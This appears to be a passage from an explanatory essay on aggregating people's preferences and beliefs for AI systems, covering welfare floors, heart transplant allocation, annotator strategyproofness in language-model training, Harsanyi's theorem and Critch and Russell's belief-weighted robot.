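Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, consider a floor on each user's welfare, set at what that user would achieve without the system. In their model, an algorithm draws up a shortlist and a user who sometimes makes mistakes picks from it. They prove that a deterministic algorithm can always achieve the largest total welfare, but that in some cases only a random one makes every user better off. For example, suppose the shortlist has just one film, 60 per cent of users enjoy only a horror film, 40 per cent enjoy only a comedy, and each user who searches alone finds the right one 40 per cent of the time. Always showing the horror film satisfies 60 per cent of users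 but fails everyone who wants the comedy. Showing each film half the time satisfies only 50 per cent of users on average, but gives both groups a better chance than the 40 per cent they would have alone.

### What happened with real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to four sets of choices that people had made between two options. For each person, they fitted a set of weights with the Bradley-Terry formula. They also tested how well such weights predict choices left out of the fit:

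| Choices about | People in the test | Choices per person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 77 | 480 | 87.8% |
| Which group gets donated food | 19 | 45 | 79.5% |
| Which language model answer is better | 2,387 | 57 | 74.5% |
| Whom a car should spare in a trolley problem | 200 | 69 | 60.1% |

The kidney figure is close to the best possible, because people who saw the same question twice changed their answer 6.9 per cent of the time. The trolley figure is not much better than guessing, so calculations of who gains and loses in that case are much less certain. Allowing the value of a feature to rise or fall along its range improved both measures of fit only for kidneys. If people's utilities had this more flexible form, a system that ignored it would lose at most 4 per cent of total welfare in any of the four cases.

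They report that, for the language model answers, both maximising total welfare and ordinary training leave some annotators below zero, meaning that a coin toss between the two answers would suit them better. A floor keeps everyone at or above the chosen level, but average welfare drops, and drops further as the floor rises towards zero. A few people account for most of this drop. Removing one of them from the data would make almost everyone else better off, just as Ann would get 200 instead of 125 if Bob left. These results come from calculations with the fitted preferences, not from a newly trained chatbot.

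Whether the floor is worth the loss it causes depends on what those few people want. Someone who belongs to a minority that the model serves badly has a strong claim to protection. But an annotator who consistently prefers insulting answers would also fall below zero under a polite model, and the floor would require the model to be ruder. Like any rule that uses only utilities, the method treats both people alike, so the designer has to decide beforehand which preferences deserve protection.

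The common unit again comes from how consistently people choose, so people who read carefully, and therefore choose more consistently, have more influence on the total. A floor at zero avoids part of this problem, because multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten doesn't change which cases leave him above zero.

### Averaging values for heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, dealt with the common unit differently. They asked people what results the whole system for allocating donor hearts should achieve, then used a computer to find a policy that achieves them. American officials are reviewing how they allocate donor hearts, and such reviews usually involve asking people which patients should have priority, for example whether blood type should matter more than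 distance. Zilberstein and colleagues think this confuses ends with means.

Each respondent compared pairs of results. In one pair, option B had 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list each year than option A and 0.7 more years of life per donor heart, but 55 fewer transplants for people from disadvantaged communities. Respondents could also answer that a pair was too close to call.

As in the kidney example, the researchers assumed that utility is a weighted sum, here of six objectives. Each answer rules out the weights that would have led to a different answer. The program chose its early questions to rule out large parts of the remaining range of weights, then switched to a method guaranteed to reach a given accuracy if the person answers consistently. It needed about 40 questions per person on average, with a range of 17 to 74.

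Twenty-six people finished and 22 gave up. The researchers recruited them through academic communities, and more than half of those who finished had a doctorate, so the averages are weak evidence of what patients or the public value. The fitted weights predicted 76 per cent of the answers to ten further questions, or 80 per cent excluding those too close to call.

The researchers then trained an allocation policy to maximise average utility and tested it in a simulation based on real patients and donors from April to December 2019. The greedy policy in the table always picks the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life.

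| Objective | Average weight | Current policy | Greedy policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplants within a year of joining the list | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate for biologically hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
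| Transplant rate for disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per heart (fewer is better) | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Average utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

The highest possible utility, given perfect knowledge of future donors and patients, would have been 0.466. The trained policy reaches 95 per cent of this maximum and the current policy 66 per cent. But these percentages depend on where the utility scale has its zero. Adding 0.1 to every utility would leave the differences between the policies unchanged but raise the current policy to 72 per cent. The gain in years of life is a prediction. The policy uses predicted years of life to choose patients, and the simulation uses predictions to score it, so prediction errors could make the policy look better than it is.

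### What the scaling decides

A person's comparisons determine only the ratios between her weights. Doubling all her weights would not change her answers, so the researchers had to choose a scale for each person's weights before averaging them. They scaled each person's weights so that the squares add up to 1. They note that one could instead make the weights themselves add up to 1, and the two methods can give different results.

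Suppose Ann cares only about years of life, while Bob cares equally about years of life and transplants for disadvantaged communities, with each objective on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Ann's weights | Bob's weights | Average, rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Squares add up to 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.71 and 0.29 |

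Suppose a policy raises the score for years of life by 0.10 and lowers the score for disadvantaged communities by 0.27. If the weights add up to 1, the policy is an improvement, because the weighted gain is 0.075 and the weighted loss is 0.0675. If the squares of the weights add up to 1 instead, the policy makes things worse, because the gain is 0.071 and the loss is 0.079.

If each person's weights add up to 1, everyone's utility runs from 0 when all objectives are at their worst to 1 when all are at their best, as in relative utilitarianism. If the squares of the weights add up to 1 instead, people who care about many objectives have more influence. Someone who values all six objectives equally has weights that total about 2.45, compared with 1 for someone who values only one.

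The range of each objective can also affect how much influence a person has. Suppose the researchers had doubled the range of the score for disadvantaged communities, so that going from 0 to 1 meant twice as many extra transplants. To express the same preferences, Bob would have to give that score twice the weight he gives years of life. If his weights must still add up to 1, they become 0.33 for years of life and 0.67 for the score. In the original units both are 0.33 instead of 0.5, so Bob loses a third of his influence even though his preferences haven't changed.

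These choices probably don't affect the comparison with the current policy. The trained policy does better on five of the six objectives, and only someone who gave a lot of weight to distance would reject it. The choices matter more for the comparison with the greedy policy, which saves slightly more years of life but does less for both groups that have trouble getting a heart.

Even with an ideal scale, the result would be an average of 26 people's opinions about a health system, not a sum of patients' well-being. Each respondent is more like Harsanyi's evaluator than like one of the people affected, so the average is a compromise between evaluators.

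### Training language models for egalitarian rules

Developers have also applied stated welfare functions to language models. In 2022 Michiel Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model to write statements that a whole group could accept on contested political questions. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each statement, and a social welfare function combined the predictions. In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which sorts annotators into types by their choices, fits a reward model for each type and then trains the language model for whichever type is worst off.

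Both methods need to know which answers came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot support an egalitarian rule, however many people take part. Suppose a chatbot can give three answers, and each of these populations consists of two equally large groups:

| Population | Ranking in one half | Ranking in the other half | Answer that nobody ranks last |
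|---|---|---|---|
| North | A, B, C | C, B, A | B |
| South | B, A, C | C, A, B | A |

If a person's favourite gives her a utility of 1, her second choice 0.5 and her last choice 0, all three answers have the same total in both populations. Under both maximin and the product of utilities, B is best in North and A is best in South. But in both populations, every answer wins half of its comparisons against each of the others. A developer who asks each person to compare one pair of answers sees the same data in both places and can't tell which answer to choose.

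In this example, asking each person two questions solves the problem, because the developer can then see which opinions go together. Suppose everyone chooses between A and B, and then between B and C. People who choose A over B also choose B over C in North, but choose C over B in South, so the developer can tell the two populations apart.

Asking people to pick the best of all three answers also works. In North, nobody picks B, although B wins half of its comparisons. Someone who doesn't rank B first prefers it to at most one of the other two answers, so B can win half of its comparisons only if everyone ranks it second.

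Halpern and colleagues report that if utility is a weighted sum of known features, and some further conditions hold, two comparisons per person reveal how common each type of preference is. They also report that choices among three options reveal almost everything under similar conditions. These results assume unlimited data, so they don't show how many people a developer would need to ask. With noisy answers and dozens of features, the number could be very large.

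Recording how long annotators take to choose doesn't require them to answer more questions. A quick choice may mean that Ann has a strong preference, that she reads quickly, or that one answer is very short, so a developer would have to compare her times with her usual speed and allow for the length of the answers.

Even with better data, choices don't reveal each person's zero point. Moving the zero points doesn't change which option has the highest sum of utilities, but it can change which option maximin or the product selects. The three-answer example avoided this problem by giving everyone's last choice a utility of 0, and Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid it by giving coin tosses a welfare of 0. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off user has to choose a similar benchmark.

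### The incentive to exaggerate

If a system gives more weight to strong preferences, people have a reason to overstate theirs. In the kidney example, Bob could claim that each year of life and of waiting matters four times as much to him as it really does. He would then seem to prefer Quinn by 8 points, which outweighs Ann's 6, so the system would always pick Quinn. Bob's true welfare would rise from −25 to 75, Ann's would fall from 200 to −100, and the true total would fall from 175 to −25.

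A floor of zero for each of them limits the damage. The same lie then lowers Paul's chance of getting the kidney only to 33 per cent, because any lower chance would put Ann below zero. But floors also give Bob a reason to tell a different lie. He could understate how much he likes the system's decision in the easy choice, so that he seems to need more compensation in the hard one. If he claimed to prefer Rosa by only half a point, the system would lower Paul's chance from 75 to 62.5 per cent, and Bob's true welfare would rise from 0 to 12.5.

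A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. One such rule is a random dictatorship, which draws a person at random for each choice and selects the option she prefers. How strongly she claims to prefer it makes no difference, and lying about which option she prefers can only hurt her. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can match the average results of this lottery, or come as close as one likes, without anyone running it. Holding a majority vote on each choice is also strategyproof.

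The price is that the system ignores how much people care. In the kidney example, a random dictatorship picks Paul half the time, which gives Ann 50 and Bob 25, for a total of 75 instead of 175. In the four sets of real choices, the losses of total welfare were smaller:

| Choices about | Welfare lost under a random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 0.66 |
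| Language model answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

More lopsided votes produce a larger margin and smaller losses. If nearly everyone agrees, it hardly matters whom the system draws. In theory, the loss has no upper limit. If 90 people prefer one option by 1 point and 10 people prefer the other by 10 points, the second option has the larger total, by 100 to 90. But a random dictatorship picks it only 10 per cent of the time, less often than a coin toss would.

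Ordinary training on comparisons comes close to a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that both methods give everyone the same average welfare if annotators always choose the option they prefer, if they all label each kind of choice equally often, and if the model later faces the same mix of choices. Annotators then gain nothing by exaggerating, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly they prefer an option. The result applies to a model that chooses between two options with the probabilities it learned, but not to one that always gives the highest-scoring of several outputs. In the earlier example with three outputs, the majority could gain by pretending to dislike a popular compromise.

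Less drastic remedies keep some information about intensity. Making everyone's weights the same size, as in the heart transplant study, prevents people from exaggerating all their concerns at once. However, a respondent who wants slightly more weight on one objective can still pretend to care about nothing else. Wojtowicz and colleagues also mention an approximately strategyproof method by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues. It fits separate weights for each annotator and takes the median instead of the average, so moving an extreme report further out changes nothing. But the median also ignores how strongly a minority really feels.

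Hall and colleagues prefer measuring losses to asking people about them, because nobody can misreport a meter reading. The grid operator can measure how many kilowatt-hours each household loses. But if Bob's contract pays twice as much per kilowatt-hour as Ann's, the same cut costs him twice as much, and the operator would still count their losses as equal. A measurement is a good enough substitute for people's true losses only if both would rank the possible decisions in the same order.

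Response times have a similar appeal because annotators don't normally think of them as part of their answer. That appeal would disappear as soon as annotators learned that quick answers count for more.

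## One AI acting for people who hold different beliefs

The designers in the previous section chose a welfare function and then built a system to maximise it. Harsanyi's theorem shows that if everyone assigns the same probabilities to events, an AI acting for many people must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, which again represent preferences. Some writers on AI conclude that there is little to choose, but the assumption of shared probabilities may not hold when an AI serves rival companies, two countries or the whole of humanity.

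### Harsanyi's theorem and coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer. The AI would still need a way to combine the wishes of people who disagree even then. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives one from three axioms:

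- Every person and the AI satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- If every person prefers one option to another, so does the AI.
- There is at least one pair of options such that everyone prefers the first to the second.

The options include gambles. Harsanyi started from Pareto indifference instead of the last two axioms, but it follows from them. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and everyone prefers C to D. Then everyone prefers A with a tiny chance of C to B with the same tiny chance of D. The AI must share that preference however tiny the chance, so by continuity it can't prefer B to A. By the same reasoning, it can't prefer A to B.

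The post argues that any other rule could lead the AI to a choice that everyone thinks is worse. In the comments, its author gives an example with maximin. Ann's utilities for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 4, and Bob's are 4, 1 and 0. The AI is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or a choice between B and C. Under maximin it picks B in either case, so Ann and Bob each expect a utility of 1. If it maximises the sum, it picks A from the first pair and C from the second, so each of them expects 2. Before they know which choice the AI will face, both would prefer it to maximise the sum.

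However, the axioms barely constrain the weights. An AI that serves Ann and ignores everyone else satisfies all three, because they allow weights of zero. The author accepts this point and suggests agreeing on a way to scale people's utilities, which has the problems described earlier.

### Altruists, newcomers and fighters

Equal weights on people's preferences can be unfair even if the scaling is right. An example from the comments concerns an egoist, whose utility is his own welfare E, and an altruist, whose utility is the average of her welfare A and the egoist's. The sum of their utilities is

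E + (A + E)/2 = 1.5E + 0.5A.

The egoist's welfare counts three times as much as the altruist's, because both people care about it. An AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would rather give the egoist 4 units of welfare than give the altruist 10. Giving the altruist's utility extra weight narrows the gap, but the two people's welfare counts equally only if the AI ignores the egoist's utility. The AI could instead add up each person's own welfare, but then it would need to separate what people want for themselves from what they want for others.

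The theorem also assumes a fixed group of people. If the AI counts everyone alive when it starts, people can gain influence by having more children who share their values, or by killing people who don't. One commenter imagined the United States attacking Russia with nuclear weapons just before the AI starts. The author suggested fixing the list of people at an earlier date, possibly the date of the comment, but offered this only as a crude guess.

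Another commenter asked what happens if the AI must leave nobody worse off, in expectation, than they would be without it. Suppose one person wants the universe turned into paperclips and another wants it turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of getting their way. If the AI is certain to choose one person's outcome, the other is worse off than if they had fought. Tossing a coin gives each a 50 per cent chance, so both would accept it. But no weighted sum of their utilities ranks the coin toss above both certain outcomes.

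One reply is to toss the coin first and then build whichever AI the winner wants. That AI would maximise a weighted sum, and both people would have had their 50 per cent chance. The commenter objected that the two people would have reached the fair compromise themselves, and the AI would not represent it. This objection seems minor if both people accept the toss, but the loser also has to abide by the result.

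### A bet that both people want

The examples so far involve no disagreement about facts. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use a simple case that does. Ann and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Ann is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, while Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour itself.

Suppose each person's utility equals their share of the cake. They could split it evenly, or agree that Ann gets all of it if it is red and Bob gets all of it if it is green. Each expects a utility of 0.9 from the bet and 0.5 from the split, so both prefer the bet.

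If the robot maximises the sum of their utilities using its own probability p that the cake is red, the bet is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1, and the split is also worth 1. No value of p makes the bet better, so the robot violates the Pareto principle for gambles. With unequal weights, the robot may rank the bet above the split, but it will rank giving the whole cake to the person with the larger weight at least as high as the bet.

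The conflict extends beyond this one bet. Suppose some prizes matter only to Ann, such as a favourite dessert that Bob doesn't like. If her utility is again proportional to her share, she finds getting the whole dessert if the cake is red as good as getting nine tenths of it for certain. Bob is indifferent, so by Pareto indifference the robot must also find these prospects equally good. If it gives Ann's utility any weight, its probability for red must be 90 per cent. But by the same argument with prizes that matter only to Bob, the probability must be 10 per cent if his utility has any weight. The robot can't have both probabilities, so it must give one person's utility no weight.

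### The impossibility results

In Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, a group forms a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome, and then maximises expected utility. The paper imposes four conditions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities.
- The group's utilities depend only on its members' utilities.
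- If all members assign the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
- The group never chooses an option when another is better by its members' own lights.

Only a dictatorial rule for beliefs meets all four, so the group has to adopt one member's probabilities whatever the others think.

Philippe Mongin's 1995 theorem uses a framework by the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 how to derive a person's probabilities from her preferences between bets. The theorem doesn't assume that the group combines beliefs and values separately. Mongin and Pivato state the result for two people. Suppose that both people and the evaluator satisfy Savage's axioms, the evaluator respects the Pareto principle for bets, and the two people agree on at least one pair of prospects. If their utility functions differ in more than their unit and zero, the two people must have identical probabilities.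 If their utility functions are the same, their probabilities can differ, and the evaluator can use a weighted average of them.

Replacing expected utility theory with a weaker one doesn't help much. Mongin and Pivato report that the conflict remains even if the theory only has to satisfy the dominance principle that Fleming used.

Exact probabilities are implausible, but replacing them with ranges doesn't always remove the conflict. In 2016 Eric Danan and colleagues allowed each person a range of probabilities and assumed that she prefers one prospect to another only if it does better at every probability in her range. If Ann's range for a red cake is 60 to 90 per cent and Bob's is 40 to 70, an AI can give weight to both people by using probabilities between 60 and 70. But if Bob's range is 10 to 40, the ranges don't overlap and the AI has to ignore either Ann or Bob.

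Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves a more pessimistic result for people who regard some probabilities as more plausible than others. Overlapping ranges are then not enough to keep the AI from having to ignore someone, and everyone must share a most plausible probability. If Ann finds 61 per cent most plausible and Bob finds 60 per cent, the AI has to ignore one of them, even if both take every figure from 40 to 80 per cent seriously. Like the argument with the desserts, the proof requires each person to have two outcomes that matter only to them.

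A weaker Pareto principle avoids this. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes another result by Danan and colleagues, in which the AI may use any mixture of people's probabilities. If Ann's range is 60% to 90% and Bob's is 10% to 40%, the AI's range could run from 10% to 90%. But with such a wide range, it couldn't rank many of the options that depend on the colour of the cake.

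### Agreement for conflicting reasons

An evaluator who faces this conflict can take the ex ante approach, which respects people's own forecasts but gives up judging everything by a single set of probabilities. Or she can take the ex post approach, which uses one set of probabilities for everyone but sometimes overrules a unanimous preference.

The main argument for overruling people is that their agreement may be what *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) calls "spurious". Mongin's obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides who agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. If the winner would gain 10 units of utility, the loser would lose 20, and each side is 90 per cent sure of winning, then each expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so both prefer war to peace. But total utility falls by 10 whichever side wins. Both sides want the war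 only because at least one of them is badly wrong about its chances.

The objection applies even when the total is positive. In an example by Mongin and Pivato, the winner gains 20 and the loser loses 10, and each person is 60 per cent sure of winning. Both expect to gain 8. A utilitarian would accept this prospect too, because the total rises by 10 whoever wins, but Ann and Bob each accept it because they think they will probably win. Mongin argues that their agreement should carry no authority of its own when their reasons conflict.

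The objection relies on a distinction between values and facts. An evaluator has to accept that Ann likes cake, but can check whether Ann's forecast fits the evidence. Respecting people's preferences about their own lives doesn't obviously require respecting their mistakes about the weather. This seems right when evidence could settle the disagreement, and less clear when two reasonable people have seen the same evidence and still disagree.

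### Judging by one set of probabilities

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise in 2004 that applies the Pareto principle only to prospects that depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. The principle no longer applies to the cake bet, because Ann and Bob disagree about the colour. The evaluator must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of utilities and use a weighted average of people's probabilities.

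Mongin and Pivato show that agreement can still mislead. In a version of their example, there is a 49 per cent chance that a leak is in the left pipe, a 49 per cent chance that it is in the right pipe, and a 2 per cent chance that it is in the middle pipe. Ann inspects the right pipe, Bob inspects the left pipe, and neither finds a leak.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inspections | 49% | 2% | 49% |
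| Ann, after hers | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Bob, after his | 0% | 4% | 96% |
| Average | 48% | 4% | 48% |

A repair crew can replace both outer pipes or only the middle one. Ann and Bob agree that replacing the outer pipes has a 96 per cent chance of success, so the compromise requires the evaluator to recommend replacing them. But the two inspections together prove that the leak is in the middle pipe. The evaluator should combine Ann's and Bob's evidence, which the averages don't contain.

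When an AI averages people's probabilities, the result also depends on whether it averages before or after seeing the evidence. Suppose the cake's box has a label that Ann and Bob agree is nine times as likely to be there if the cake is red as if it isn't. Their probabilities for red start at 90 and 10 per cent, with an average of 50. Once they see the label, Ann's probability rises to 98.8 per cent and Bob's to 50, which makes the average 74.4. An AI that began with the average of 50 and then saw the label would arrive at 90.

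Geometric averaging solves this problem. Ann's odds of 9 to 1 and Bob's of 1 to 9 multiply to 1, whose square root is 1, so the AI starts at even odds. After Ann and Bob update on the label, their odds are 81 to 1 and 1 to 1. The geometric average is 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, which is also what the AI would get by updating its even odds by Bayes' rule. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that a group that obeys expected utility theory and learns by Bayes' rule must combine beliefs geometrically and values by a weighted sum, given continuity and a minimal Pareto condition.

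According to the LessWrong post, differing beliefs hardly matter for CEV, because a powerful AI would have better estimates than anyone and the second axiom could refer to what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI did. This is the ex post approach, and it handles the leak well if the AI learns about both inspections. A commenter replied that the answer may depend on whether people share the same prior probabilities, which they hold before seeing any evidence. If they don't, giving everyone the same information may not bring them to the same conclusion, and the AI's own prior must then be justified.

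Separating outcomes from forecasts is also a problem. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse argue that what counts as an outcome in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. For example, "Ann gets the cake" leaves open whether the cake is stale, and Ann and Bob may disagree about how likely that is. An evaluator who keeps adding such details may keep reversing her ranking of the same two options.

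### Weights that follow successful predictions

Critch and Russell take the ex ante approach. They ask which plans are efficient by Ann's and Bob's own beliefs, meaning that no other plan raises one person's expected utility without lowering the other's. A plan specifies what the robot will do after every possible series of observations, and Ann and Bob choose it before the robot observes anything.

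In their version of the cake example, half a cake is worth 20 to each person and a whole cake is worth 30. Ann and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet and 20 from the split. A robot with fixed weights never carries out the bet. It gives Ann the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, gives Bob the whole cake if her weight is below one third, and splits the cake if her weight is in between. If her weight is exactly one third or two thirds, two of these options tie, but one person still expects less than 27.

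Critch and Russell prove that an efficient plan must choose, after observations o, the action a that maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁(U₁ | o, a) + w₂P₂(o)E₂(U₂ | o, a).

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁(o) is the probability Ann gave in advance to what the robot has observed, and E₁ is the expected value of Ann's utility U₁ under her own beliefs. The terms for Bob are defined the same way. The robot therefore uses each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person, and multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability they gave to the observations.

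If Ann and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, the update is:

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to red | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| New weight, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Giving Ann the whole cake is now worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it is worth 20, and giving Bob the whole cake is worth 3, so Ann gets the cake. If the cake is green, the weights reverse and Bob gets it. This is the bet they both wanted. If Ann and Bob had the same beliefs, every observation would multiply both weights by the same number, and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

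The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests reading the weights as probabilities in a fiction. The robot acts as if either Ann is right about the world and her utility is the correct one to pursue, or Bob is right about both. The weights are not the robot's confidence in each person's forecasts, and Critch recognises that good predictions don't make a person's values correct. He also points out that the shift in weights isn't an assumption, since Ann and Bob give up a deal they both want if they refuse it.

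### Why the shift may be unwelcome

The deal may look much worse to anyone else. Whatever colour the cake is, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while the split would have produced 40. Ann and Bob accept this loss because each expects the other to bear it, so the objection about spurious agreement fully applies.

Shifting weights also give better-informed people more power. If one AI served a whole country in this way, people with little education or access to reliable news would gradually lose influence over everything it did, including decisions about their own health care. Their interests would matter as much as before, and their poor forecasts might be a sign that they needed more help.

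Luck also affects the weights. Suppose the robot observes whether it rains on each of ten days. Ann gives rain a 60 per cent chance every day, Bob gives it 40 per cent, and neither changes their mind. Each rainy day multiplies Ann's weight relative to Bob's by 1.5, and each dry day divides it by 1.5. After seven rainy days and three dry ones, Ann's weight has risen from 50 to more than 83 per cent. If the true chance of rain is 50 per cent, Ann and Bob are equally wrong, but a result at least this lopsided, either way, still occurs about a third of the time.

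The proof assumes that Ann and Bob know each other's beliefs and continue to disagree. Usually Bob's confidence would give Ann some reason to doubt her own forecast, since he may have seen something she hasn't. Critch suggests that she might accept a lower weight in return for Bob's information, but he leaves the terms of that trade to future work.

He also warns that people may have reasons to misreport their beliefs. In the cake example, suppose Bob claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, the products are 0.45 for Ann and 0.25 for Bob, so Ann's new weight is about 64 per cent and the robot splits the cake. If it is green, Bob still gets all of it. Bob now expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29 by his real beliefs, instead of 27. Ann expects only 18, less than she would get from an even split.

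Efficiency doesn't determine the starting weights either. A plan that serves only Ann is efficient, but Bob would never agree to it. Critch therefore thinks a satisfactory method must also give each side at least what it expects to get without a deal.

Despite these problems, people's own forecasts are hard to ignore if they have to agree to share an AI. Critch and Russell considered two nations that could either build one powerful system together or race to build their own. Each nation will use its own forecasts to compare these options, even if a neutral evaluator thinks those forecasts are wrong. A plan that lets both nations bet on their beliefs can therefore attract them when a fixed compromise can't. But the plan only works if both remain willing to honour the agreement after the bets are settled, when one of them may have lost most of its influence over the system.
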